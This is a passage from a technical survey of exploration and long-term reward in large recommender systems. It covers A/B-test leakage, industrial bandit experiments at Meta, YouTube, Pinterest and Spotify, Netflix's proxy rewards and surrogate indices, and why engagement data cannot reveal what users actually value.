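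$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)}{\tfrac12\pi(a\mid x)+\tfrac12\pi'(a\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two policies. This weight is zero when they are equally likely to show the item. If two rankers that make no random choices agree on 90% of visits, the variance falls by about 90%, so a tenth of the traffic would give the same precision.

Both methods assume that one group's experience doesn't affect the other's. In a test of exploration, that assumption usually fails.

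### How the control group learns for free

An ordinary A/B test divides users at random, explores with one group and compares the two. But the company normally trains one model on everybody's responses, so exploring with one group also affects what the other is shown. Suppose an established video has a click rate of 5%, and the test group is shown ten new videos a thousand times each. Nine have a click rate of 3% and one has a rate of 8%. Compared with showing the established video every time, the test group loses 180 clicks on the nine and gains 30 on the tenth, a net loss of 150.

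The shared model now has data on the 8% video and recommends it to both groups. Each group gains 3,000 clicks over its next 100,000 views. In the A/B test, exploration appears to have lost 150 clicks, even though it left the test group 2,850 clicks better off and the control group 3,000.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in a country-level test on a large recommender. The system promoted recently published content in the treated countries, but viewing of recent content also rose in control countries where viewing habits had overlapped heavily with those in treated countries. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might have followed the same trend anyway, although the treated countries showed almost no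 relationship between overlap and viewing of recent content.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that leakage can make the worse algorithm win when a greedy algorithm is tested against UCB or epsilon-greedy. When greedy runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a constant, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing at least logarithmically. A long enough test therefore favours greedy, even if greedy would do much worse when used across the whole platform.

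An ordinary A/B test still identifies the worse algorithm if it explores too much, but makes it look better if it explores too little. Companies that rely on these tests will therefore tend to choose systems that explore less than they should. The proof covers a fixed set of arms with no user features, which is simpler than any large recommender, but it suggests a practical check: giving the apparent winner more traffic in steps. If average results across all users get worse, the apparent winner was probably benefiting from data produced by the other group's exploration.

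Small test groups are also a problem because, as Su and colleagues note, exploring on 1% to 5% of traffic often changes the training data too little for even the test group to see much benefit. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that several changes at Roblox did better after launch than in their tests. One was a new thumbnail format that had shown no significant effect in its test. They think developers may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit it after launch. They don't give the size of these gains or a way to separate them from other trends after launch.

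### Separating the training data

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each group, using only that group's responses. Each model then has less data, and Brennan and colleagues point out that this can hurt one algorithm more than the other. Training separate models also takes more computation for companies that run many tests at once.

In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes training each model on all the data but weighting the data differently for each. Suppose half of users are in each group, but 80% of the views of long videos come from the test group. Si would count each long-video view 1.6 times when training the test group's model and 0.4 times when training the control group's. Each model then trains on roughly the mix of videos that its own group watches. Si tested this only in simulations, and Brennan and colleagues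 think the probabilities needed to set the weights may be hard to estimate in practice.

In the email test described earlier, LinkedIn kept the two groups' data separate, which is one reason its result is relatively convincing. Meta tried both separate and shared data, one after the other.

### Meta's two-phase test

Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, describe a test on Meta's short videos, on a platform with more than a billion users. The arms were a few hundred topics, each a cluster of similar videos. For user $u$ and topic $a$, the system computed

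$$\sum_k w_k\,\hat r_k(u,a) + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_{u,a}}}.$$

The sum is the ordinary ranking score, a weighted total of predicted responses such as plays, likes, comments and shares. The second term is a UCB bonus, where $N_u$ counts the recommendations the user has received, $N_{u,a}$ counts those on topic $a$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the system explores.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a user who has clicked on 99 of 100 football videos and one of three romantic ones. If these are the only recommendations so far and clicks are the only reward, football scores $0.99 + 0.22\gamma$ and romance scores $0.33 + 1.24\gamma$. Romance scores higher once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.64. Because the counts are separate for each user, the bonus directs exploration at what that user might like, rather than favouring videos just because they are new.

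The two groups were the same size. In the three-week first phase, both used a model trained on everyone's data. In the two-week second phase, each group had its own model, retrained daily on its own users' responses. Guo and colleagues expected the first phase to give a lower bound on the benefit and the second an upper bound.

Plays rose by around 0.5% overall in the test group. The gain shrank over the first phase, then grew again after the engineers separated the data. This pattern fits leakage, because the control group would have caught up while it could learn from the test group's exploration. But people may also have clicked on unfamiliar topics at first just because the topics were new. Guo and colleagues suggest such a novelty effect for some early changes in how people watched.

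The second phase doesn't establish the size of the benefit either. Each model learned from only some of the platform's users, and exploration helps more when data are scarce, so a model trained on all users' responses might have gained less from it.

Plays can also rise because people skip more, since a video abandoned after a couple of seconds still counts as a play. During the first phase, users in the test group began skipping more and rewatching less. By the end of the second phase, their skip rate was statistically indistinguishable from the control group's, and they rewatched more. That makes the later gain more credible as a sign of better recommendations, although it covers only two weeks.

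### Splitting the videos as well as the viewers

Even with separate training data, the test and control groups still choose from the same videos. If a new video finds its first fans in the test group and then becomes popular with everyone, researchers can't credit its success to one group. Su and colleagues wanted to count such successes on Google's short-video platform, almost certainly YouTube's, so they divided the videos as well as the users. Users see only the videos assigned to their group, and all videos from one creator stay together.

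The share of users who explore has to match the share of videos they explore. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get about a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get after a full launch. Limiting those users to 5% of the videos raises the views per video to about the full-launch level.

The exploring system in the main experiment was much simpler than a bandit, with no posterior and no confidence bonus. It reserved some places in the feed for videos that were new or had few positive interactions. It nominated those that resembled what the user had watched before, and the ordinary ranking model put them in order.

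A system could make new videos look successful just by showing them a lot. Su and colleagues avoided this by ending a video's special treatment once it had a set number of positive interactions. They counted only the interactions it received afterwards, when it competed with everything else in its group.

| Positive interactions after exploration ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
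| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

In the last three rows, the number of very popular videos grew about as much as the number of moderately popular ones. The gains should have shrunk at higher thresholds if exploration had mainly given mediocre videos a brief lift. The ordinary system had evidently been missing many videos that large audiences would like. The seven-day gap also widened during the experiment, because creators in the test group went on to make more videos that found an audience.

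In a test of the same design, the neural-linear ranker raised the two seven-day counts by only 5.3% and 5.7%. The two systems may have explored to very different degrees, so this doesn't show that reserved places are a better method. It does make the 50% figure evidence for giving new videos a chance, not for Thompson sampling. Su and colleagues also don't report what viewers lost in the meantime because of the reserved places.

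Later work suggests that who sees a new item matters as well as how many trial views it gets. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that YouTube engineers added to an exploration system for short videos. The filter keeps a Beta posterior for each new video's overall satisfaction rate and withholds the video from anyone whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the posterior mean. For example, if 40 of 100 viewers were satisfied and the prior is uniform, the cut-off is about 31%. In a test that split both users and videos, the filter reduced exploratory views by 20% but increased the number of videos the main system could recommend by 10%.

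### Taking part of the catalogue away

The counts in the table are about videos and don't show that viewers were better off, since the new hits might have taken views from older ones. Su and colleagues therefore ran a separate four-week experiment with a smaller catalogue. Each group received 5% of traffic and used the same recommender, but the researchers removed a random share of the videos for the test group. The removed videos stayed the same for each user throughout but differed between users, so no video disappeared for everybody.

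A smaller catalogue could also have left the ranking model with fewer candidates, so the retrieval systems nominated more videos before the removal. If the experiment removed 20%, for instance, they would nominate 1.25 times as many.

The number of satisfied daily users fell in every version of the test, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues infer that helping more videos find an audience would raise satisfaction. From this and the first experiment, they argue that exploration benefits users in the long run.

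The inference is plausible, but adding videos through exploration may help less than a random cut of the same size hurts. Suppose the catalogue has 50 videos that one viewer would love. A random 10% cut removes about five of them. Exploration that adds 10% more videos may not add another five that the viewer would love, and even if it does, the viewer may not have time to watch them. The popular videos in the first experiment suggest that the additions can be as good as the existing videos. Su and colleagues nevertheless accept that the benefit may level off beyond a certain size.

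The measure of satisfaction is also indirect. A "satisfied daily user" is someone who had satisfying interactions that day according to a model that predicts survey answers. If the model relies on signals such as watch time, a change that makes people watch less will lower predicted satisfaction even if they feel no worse off. Su and colleagues don't report the two groups' actual survey answers, so the experiment is good evidence that a smaller catalogue reduces predicted satisfaction, but weaker evidence about what users would say if asked.

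### Pinterest's alternative

Pinterest considered splitting its content in this way and decided against it. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing every type of content across the home feed, related items and search would take too many resources. Restricting people to a small part of the catalogue also makes the service worse for them, which limits how many tests can run at once. And such a split can't accurately measure how users would respond with the full catalogue available, which is why Su and colleagues needed a second experiment.

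Pinterest instead keeps a group of users who see nothing created after the experiment began. The comparison group gets new content but loses an equal amount of content at random, so both groups choose from catalogues of the same size. The difference in successful sessions between the groups measures what the new content adds. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that exploration made results worse in the short term, but that a gain in retention outweighed the loss.

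Between 2024 and 2025, the benefit of new content grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. If new content had raised successful sessions by 1% in 2024, for example, 24% growth in that benefit would mean it raised them by 1.24% in 2025. For shopping sessions, Gudmundsson and colleagues report the benefit itself, which was 18.5% in 2025, several times larger than for other sessions.

This design directly measures what the YouTube removals could only suggest, because it compares people who can see new content with people who can't. But it measures the value of all new content. Someone who can't see anything from the past year misses new products and this season's fashions, some of which a system with no deliberate exploration would have surfaced anyway. The growth from 2024 to 2025 also coincided with many other improvements to the recommender.

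Results for individual changes give a rough idea of how much exploration itself contributed. On its related-items pages, Pinterest first added a UCB bonus based on view counts, which raised engagement with little-explored content by 3.1%. Replacing that bonus in some places with a neural-linear version raised engagement with this content by a further 5.3%. Choosing a dedicated set of promising new items raised it by 16.9%, and giving the ranking model better features raised it by 18.5%. These figures are only roughly comparable because each is a sum over separate launches, but they suggest that a team with a poor model of new content should improve the model before refining its confidence bonus.

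### Learning about items and learning about people

Most of the value shown in these experiments comes from finding good items. The largest effects, at YouTube and Pinterest, involve new content that users would otherwise not have seen. Meta's test is the clearest attempt to explore individual tastes, and its gain was about half a percent. Leakage is a weaker explanation for that small gain, because what a system learns about one person mostly helps that person, who stays in the test group.

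Su and colleagues ran another experiment that could have captured both kinds of learning. For 5% of traffic, they collected data with Thompson sampling, using the five-headed ensemble described earlier, and kept it separate from data collected without exploration. They then trained a model on each dataset and used each model in the same greedy recommender, so any difference between the groups had to come from the training data.

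The model trained on exploratory data produced more predicted satisfaction, and its lead kept growing over three months. This is the clearest evidence that exploration improves the model itself, though it doesn't account for any satisfaction lost while collecting the data. The gain probably came more from learning about videos than about viewers, since the uncertainty of such ensembles, as noted earlier, barely depended on how active a user had been.

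On a large platform, learning about items might matter more than learning about individual users' tastes, because regular users give dozens of responses a day whatever the system shows, while a new video gets none until the system shows it. The system can also recommend a good video to millions of people, whereas learning that one person likes romantic videos improves only that person's feed. This may differ for new users, but none of these experiments reports its effect on them separately.

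## Using a reward that takes weeks to arrive

A system can measure within hours whether people click on a new podcast. If the aim is for them to still be listening two months later, the full result takes two months, and by then the system has made many millions more choices. Most of the experiments described so far used quick rewards, such as clicks, plays and completed videos. A company that wants to use a slower reward has to decide what the system should learn from in the meantime.

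### Early clicks and late renewals

Clicks arrive at once but are weak evidence of lasting value. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call the click rate a simple yet strong baseline, but warn that optimising it too hard can promote clickbait. Retention, meaning that a subscriber renews or a visitor comes back, is closer to what the company wants, but they conclude that optimising for it alone is impractical.

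Noise is one reason. If a better recommender raised the monthly renewal rate from 95.0% to 95.1%, a test would need about 740,000 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need about 8,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 5% to 6%. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty at Google, where return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

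It is also hard to tell which recommendation led to the reward. A subscriber who renews in March may have seen thousands of recommendations since February. Even if one podcast kept her subscribed, the credit could go to the recommendation that introduced it or to a later one that reminded her of it.

### Spotify's clickiness and stickiness

Engineers at Spotify reduced the credit problem by giving a recommendation credit only for later listening to the same item. Maystre and colleagues built this system on the hypothesis that recommendations help satisfy people in the long run by starting listening habits, such as following a podcast from week to week. They scored each podcast for each user as

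$$P(\text{discovery}\mid\text{impression}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{active days in the next 60}\mid\text{discovery}].$$

An impression occurs when the recommendation appears on the user's screen, and a discovery occurs when the user first listens to the podcast. The engineers call the chance of discovery clickiness and the expected number of days stickiness. A podcast with a 10% chance of discovery and three expected days scores 0.30, while one with a 6% chance and eight expected days scores 0.48. The older system ranked by clickiness alone, so it would have put the first podcast higher.

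This approach made listening more durable in repeated A/B tests, but it handled new podcasts badly. The stickiness model learned only from discoveries at least 60 days old, so it gave every newer podcast the same default value, even though real podcasts differ a lot. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) analysed a Spotify dataset in which the median podcast had 3.4 days of later listening per discovery, a quarter had fewer than 2.6, and a quarter had more than 4.6. Stickiness varied much more within categories than between them, so a podcast's genre is a poor guide to its stickiness.

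### A forecast for all sixty days

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Bandits*, the extended version of that study, use early listening to forecast the rest. Their method has five steps:

1. For each listener who discovers a podcast, record a 1 or a 0 for each of 60 days, depending on whether they listened. The reward is the sum.
2. Use older podcasts to estimate a typical 60-day curve, how far podcasts depart from it, and how the departures on different days go together.
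3. When a new podcast appears, start from that typical curve as the prior.
4. Each day, update the forecast for the whole curve, including the days that haven't happened yet.
5. To choose a podcast, draw one plausible curve for each candidate from its posterior, add up the 60 days and pick the highest total.

The last step is Thompson sampling, and step 4 is a Bayesian filter, a procedure that revises a probability distribution as data come in. The underlying model is

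$$\theta_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad Y_u \mid \theta_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_a, V),$$

where $\theta_a$ is podcast $a$'s average curve and $Y_u$ is one listener's record. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how podcasts differ from each other, and $V$ describes how listeners to the same podcast differ. After the first $\ell$ days of one listener's record $y$, the expected curve becomes

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\cdot,1:\ell}\left(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell}+V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\right)^{-1}\left(y_{1:\ell}-\mu_{1:\ell}\right).$$

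The last bracket is the difference between what the listener did and what the model predicted. The matrices in front spread that difference over all 60 days, giving a larger share to days that have tended to correlate with the early ones. A normal distribution is a strange model for zeros and ones, but McDonald and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the system averages over many listeners.

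### A worked example with two days

Suppose only two days count, day 2 and day 30 after discovery. On past podcasts, an average of 20% of listeners came back on day 2 and 10% on day 30. Each rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across podcasts, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.8.

A new podcast gets 100 listeners, and 30 of them return on day 2. Chance alone gives a rate based on 100 people a standard error of about 4 points, the same as the spread between podcasts, so the model moves its day-2 estimate halfway from 20% to 30%. The day-30 estimate moves by the covariance of the two days divided by the total variance of the day-2 observation:

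$$\frac{0.8\times4\times4}{4^2+4^2} = 0.4.$$

It therefore rises by 4 points, to 14%, four weeks before anyone reaches day 30. When day 30 comes, 12 of the 100 listen. If chance affects the two days independently, the estimates change as follows:

| | Day 2 | Day 30 | Days per listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 20% ± 4.0 | 10% ± 4.0 | 0.30 ± 0.08 |
| After day 2 | 25% ± 2.8 | 14% ± 3.3 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
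| After day 30 | 24.4% ± 2.4 | 12.9% ± 2.2 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |

The margins are standard deviations. Suppose the new podcast competes with an established one whose total is known to be 0.35. The new podcast's draw is higher in about a quarter of rounds before any data arrive, and in about three quarters after day 2. A rule that waited for complete records would still be using the first row at that point.

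The day-30 rate would still be uncertain even with data from a million listeners on day 2. The algorithm would know the day-2 rate almost exactly, but podcasts with the same day-2 rate differ by day 30, which leaves a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the day-30 rate. Exploration would therefore still be useful.

### What the early days are worth in the regret bound

The regret bound measures the value of early days by how much they reveal about the final reward. On day $t$, with $K$ podcasts to choose from, the expected regret per user is at most

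$$e^{-I_t}\;\sigma_R\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln K}{\sigma_R^2/s^2+N_t}}$$

plus a small rounding error. $N_t$ counts users whose 60 days are over, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of one listener's total around the podcast's mean, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those means across podcasts. The square-root part, including $\sigma_R$, is the bound for Thompson sampling that waits for complete records.

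$I_t$ is the mutual information between a podcast's true mean reward and the partial records so far, given the complete ones. The calculation assumes the system has shown that podcast to every user, so $I_t$ depends on listening habits, not on the algorithm's choices. In this model, $e^{-I_t}$ is the standard deviation of the mean reward given all the records, divided by its standard deviation given only the complete ones. If the 100 listeners in the example were the only users so far, $e^{-I_t}$ on day 2 would be 0.056/0.076, or about 0.74.

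McDonald and colleagues estimated that at Spotify, with unlimited listeners, the first eight days would explain half of the variance in podcasts' mean reward, and the first month would explain 95%. Before any record is complete, the factor is therefore about 0.71 after eight days and 0.22 after a month. If early days carried no information, average regret over $T$ days would include a term proportional to $60/T$, and showing the podcasts to more people each day would not reduce it.

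The bound is very loose. With 200 podcasts and no complete records, the waiting rule's bound is 46 times $s$, whereas picking at random would lose only about 2.7 times $s$. Even after a month of informative data, the bound is still about 10 times $s$. The bound is more useful for showing what the advantage depends on. In simulations with artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio between the two methods' actual regrets closely followed the information term.

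The theorem also assumes that the prior is right. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted prior with an uninformative one, regret rose to about that of the rule that waits 60 days. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how early listening related to later listening for past podcasts.

### A day-two proxy and a rule that waits

The main simulation used real listening records from 200 podcasts released in early 2022, with the prior fitted on 200 others from late 2021. Each time an algorithm picked a podcast, the simulation drew one of that podcast's listeners at random and revealed that listener's record day by day. All the algorithms used Thompson sampling and differed in the feedback they learned from.

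The first rival algorithm learned only from whether the listener came back on day 2. In the 2023 version of the experiment, it did about as well as the new method for a month, but then its regret per round stopped falling. It had settled on a few podcasts that drew many listeners back on day 2 but weren't the best over two months. The second rival waited for complete records, so it had no feedback to guide its choices for the first 60 days. The new method did only slightly worse than an imaginary algorithm that saw all 60 days immediately.

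Zhang and colleagues also simulated a changing catalogue of 60 podcasts, replacing the oldest every day. Over 340 days, the new method had less than half the regret of either alternative. This set-up especially disadvantages the waiting rule, because a podcast leaves after at most 60 days, just as its first complete records arrive.

The day-two rule is also a fairly weak baseline. It ignores everything after the second day, although a team that wanted a quick proxy could easily count the first week's listening. Comparing the full filter with that proxy would better show how much the filter adds.

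### The live test on Spotify's home page

Spotify tested the forecasting part of the method on a home-page shelf called "Shows you might like", which offers up to 20 podcasts the user has never played. The two-month test involved hundreds of millions of users. The control group got the earlier system, with its 60-day wait and default value for new podcasts. The test group got the same clickiness model, but a personalised version of the filter estimated stickiness.

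| Change from control | Recent podcasts | All podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per impression | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days, per impression | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days, per impression | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The shelf showed recent podcasts about as often as before, but different ones. Six months later, when Zhang and colleagues knew how sticky the podcasts really were, they found that the new system had moved impressions from the less sticky half towards the stickiest. After further tests, Spotify rolled out a version of the method to all users.

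These are very large effects for an A/B test, but the test did not include Thompson sampling. Both systems ranked podcasts by a single score with no random draws, because purposeful exploration was not a priority for the teams that ran the test. The filter's posterior variance affected how far new data moved an estimate, but podcasts with uncertain estimates got no extra exposure. The filter could still learn because it used discoveries from anywhere in the app, including searches. The estimate for a podcast that nobody discovered would have stayed at its prior.

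The control also had no information about how sticky a new podcast was. Some of the 50% gain may therefore have come from having any estimate of stickiness, and a simple count of first-week returns might have captured part of it. More frequent discoveries also account for much of the gain. If discoveries rose by just under 30% and active days by over 50%, each discovery led to at least 15% more active days on average.

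These measures count only listening that began with a click on the shelf. An hour with a new podcast may replace an hour with an old one, so the results don't show how much total listening changed.

### How Netflix builds and revises a proxy

Spotify's reward can be written as a simple sum. Netflix combines more kinds of feedback, and its engineers keep revising the combination. Pan and colleagues treat recommendation as a contextual bandit problem in which feedback ranges from an immediate skip to a renewal weeks later. They train the policy on past data to maximise a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for long-term satisfaction. The proxy might combine whether the member played a title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up.

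Some of that feedback arrives late or not at all, so Netflix predicts the missing parts from what the member has done so far. Suppose a play is worth 0.2 and finishing the series is worth 1. If a member has watched three episodes and a model gives her a 60% chance of finishing, the training example gets a reward of 0.8 today, which rises to 1.2 if she finishes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward still depends only on observed behaviour, but they find a finished series easier to reason about than a complicated function of early viewing.

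They call the process of improving the proxy "reward engineering". The team forms a hypothesis about what satisfies members, defines a new proxy, trains a policy on it and runs an A/B test. The policy doesn't optimise members' long-term behaviour directly, but that behaviour helps the team judge the proxy in tests. *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction* (Joshi, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) explains how Netflix uses past A/B tests and causal analysis of viewing data to decide which hypotheses to try first. The causal analysis has to deal with selection bias. People who finish many series may renew more often because they already liked Netflix, in which case pushing others to finish a series wouldn't make them renew.

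A/B tests often expose a bad proxy when a better model scores higher on the proxy offline but the long-term measures in the test stay flat or fall. Pan and colleagues treat the model's improvement as real and adjust the proxy until the test results are positive. This is a sensible way to find errors in a reward, but repeated attempts can also succeed by luck. If a team tests 20 revisions with no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly positive at the usual two-sided 5% level. A fresh test of the winning revision would guard against this.

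Netflix still relied on proxies in 2026. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model. Separate reward models weight each past viewing event, and the ranker learns more from events with larger weights. An event gets a larger weight if similar events were associated with members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or watching for longer. Other weights balance films against games, live events and podcasts to meet business goals.

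In a four-week test on about 10% of traffic, the ranker raised Netflix's core online metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain. The test compared two whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward weights. A long-term metric can move this little even when engineers replace the entire ranker, which is why they want a more sensitive target for everyday training.

The balance between value to members and value to the business can also be adjusted. Netflix's job notice *AI Research Engineer 6* (2026) advertises for someone to lead work on combining "member value and business value into a single, tunable framework".

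### When a short-term measure can stand in completely

Some methods go further than Netflix and use short-term measures as a complete substitute for the long-term outcome. Statisticians call such measures surrogates, a term from medicine, where cholesterol may stand in for later heart disease. A surrogate index uses old data to predict the long-term outcome $Y$ from a set of short-term measures $S$, and the prediction is then treated as the outcome. Zhang and colleagues cite a Thompson sampling algorithm that maximises such an index in place of customer retention.

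For this to work, the recommendation $A$ must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures:

$$Y \perp A \mid S.$$

The relationship between $S$ and $Y$ must also be the same as in the old data. Suppose that people who play a new podcast for 20 minutes on the first day listen on six later days, on average, while everyone else listens on two. The company turns on autoplay, and the share of people who reach 20 minutes rises from 30% to 50%. The index predicts 0.8 more days per person. If the extra 20% of people just left the podcast running, the true gain may be zero, and collecting more first-day data would narrow the system's uncertainty without correcting the estimate.

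The assumption can work well enough for routine product changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared decisions based on 14 days of Netflix data with decisions based on 63 days. The surrogate was an early version of the same metric, and the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But decisions based on the early data caught only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clear winners after 63 days. Overall agreement can be high simply because most changes have no detectable effect. If that were true of 90% of changes, a rule that always predicted no effect would agree 90% of the time.

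*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, lists cases where an early version of the target may do badly:

- The target has no obvious short version, such as the share of people who are active in a given month.
- The outcome is a rare, one-off event, such as booking a trip.
- Engagement and revenue pull against each other in the short term. Extra advertisements, for instance, can bring in money now and drive people away later.
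- The company launches a new product or changes an old one radically.

Spotify's filter avoids the strictest form of the assumption because it treats early listening as an imperfect indicator and allows for uncertainty about later days. It still relies on new podcasts resembling old ones. If a producer releases a ten-part series all at once, many people may finish it in ten days and stop. The filter would overrate the series at first by treating those ten days as a sign of a lasting habit. Data from later days would correct the estimate, which couldn't happen in a system that used only the first ten.

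### Uncertainty about future listening

Spotify's posterior represents uncertainty about how many days people will listen. The formula that turns those days into a reward is fixed, as in the systems described earlier. McDonald and colleagues note that a team could fit the weights on each day to another long-term target, but the team would have to choose that target first.

Surveys can serve the same purpose. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey in which Meta asks people whether they intend to return to the platform for similar content. The researchers recommend this question over ones about immediate satisfaction because it better predicts whether people come back the next day. The survey measures something clicks don't, but Meta still judges it by how well it predicts later use.

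Designers still have to choose a formula for the reward, however long they wait to measure it. Suppose a listener plays a five-minute news bulletin on 40 of the 60 days and a three-hour interview show on four of them. The bulletin scores higher if the formula counts days (40 to 4), but the interview show scores higher if it counts minutes (720 to 200). More data can't settle which to count, just as it can't settle the weights on likes and shares.

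## Why more engagement data cannot settle what users want

A system that counts days and a system that counts minutes can each measure its reward perfectly and still recommend different podcasts. The problem arises even with a single signal and as much data as anyone could collect.

### Two items with a million views each

Suppose a site has shown items A and B a million times each. Users clicked on A in 10% of views and on B in 6%. The standard errors are 0.03 and 0.02 percentage points, so the posterior probability that A earns more clicks is almost 1. Suppose also that 40% of the people who clicked on A were glad afterwards, compared with 80% of those who clicked on B. A pleased 4.0 people per 100 views and B pleased 4.8, so B was worth more.

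The site's log has no column for gladness. If $c$ is an item's click rate, $g$ is the share of its clickers who are glad and $D$ is the log of clicks, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c, g \mid D) \propto p(D \mid c)\, p(c, g).$$

The clicks depend only on $c$. If the prior treats click rates and gladness as unrelated, a million views leave the team's belief about $g$ unchanged. If the team assumes that people tend to like what they click on, A's high click rate will also raise the team's estimate of A's gladness. But that rise comes from the assumption, which clicks cannot test. Statisticians call a quantity like $g$ unidentified, because different values of it fit any possible log equally well.

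Clicks carry some information about which item is worth more. Users click A 1.67 times as often as B, so B is worth more only if its clickers are glad they clicked at least 1.67 times as often as A's. With uniform priors on the share of glad clickers for each item, the chance of that is 30%, down from 50% before any clicks came in. Another billion views would leave it at 30%, because clicks don't show whether users were glad they clicked.

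Thompson sampling would have stopped showing B long before the millionth view. That is the right decision for clicks, but it leaves 0.8 fewer users glad per 100 views, or 8,000 per million. If the site later began asking people whether they were glad, nearly all the answers would be about A. More exploration without asking wouldn't help, since a site that alternated between A and B forever would learn nothing more about whether users were glad.

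### One robot, three rewards

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) ran the same Thompson sampler with three different rewards. For 12 days, a small robot gave directions and chatted with visitors in a Japanese shopping mall. The sampler's six arms were combinations of speaking speed (slow, normal or fast) and answer length (concise or detailed). Each reward was 0 or 1 and had its own run of about 480 conversations.

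| Reward of 1 if | Style chosen most often | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal, detailed (50.0% of conversations) | Normal, concise (63.3%) |
| The conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye | Normal, concise (30.8%) | Normal, concise (39.2%) |
| The conversation had at least two turns | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

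The difference is clearest for the fast, detailed style. It was among the best at keeping people talking, succeeding in 70 of 117 conversations. Under the second reward, none of its 8 conversations ended with thanks or a goodbye, and the sampler almost stopped choosing it.

The order within each run is less certain. Four styles had closing rates between 33% and 39%, which is too close to separate with roughly 100 conversations each. Song and colleagues also ran each reward only once, at different times or on different floors, so the mix of visitors may explain some of the differences. Even the rating required a judgement from the researchers, who didn't count a 5 as a success because visitors in earlier studies had rated so generously that most conversations would have passed. All three samplers learned which styles did well on their own reward, but their posteriors don't show which reward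 the mall should have used.

### When people watch more than they want to

What users click on can differ from what they want for ordinary psychological reasons. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two selves. The long-run self decides whether to visit the platform and wants to watch a certain amount. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

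Four numbers describe the situation:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the long-run self while it still wants to watch.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the long-run self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

The long-run self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The impulsive self then adds another $p/(1-p)$, which have no value and still take up time. If the user visits at all, the expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ are

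$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The platform observes $T$ and never $S$. Take two feeds with $v = 4$ and $W = 1$:

| | Feed 1 | Feed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wanting more, $q$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items the user wants | 5 | 2 |
| Extra items | 1 | 4 |
| Average session | 6 items | 6 items |
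| Net value to the user | 14 | 2 |

These feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, not just the same average. Session length is the sum of two random waits, one set by $q$ and the other by $p$, and swapping $q$ and $p$ does not change the distribution of the sum. Even with a billion sessions from each feed, a platform could not tell from their lengths which feed was worth seven times as much.

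Optimising the feed for engagement can leave the user worse off. Suppose the engineers start from Feed 2 and can change only moreishness. As they raise $p$, sessions grow from 6 items towards 8 while the net value falls from 2 to 0. Past that point, the long-run self expects to lose by visiting and stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the feed with the most engagement gives the user a net value of zero. The same happens in their example where moreish items are also somewhat better, although there a little moreishness helps the user at first.

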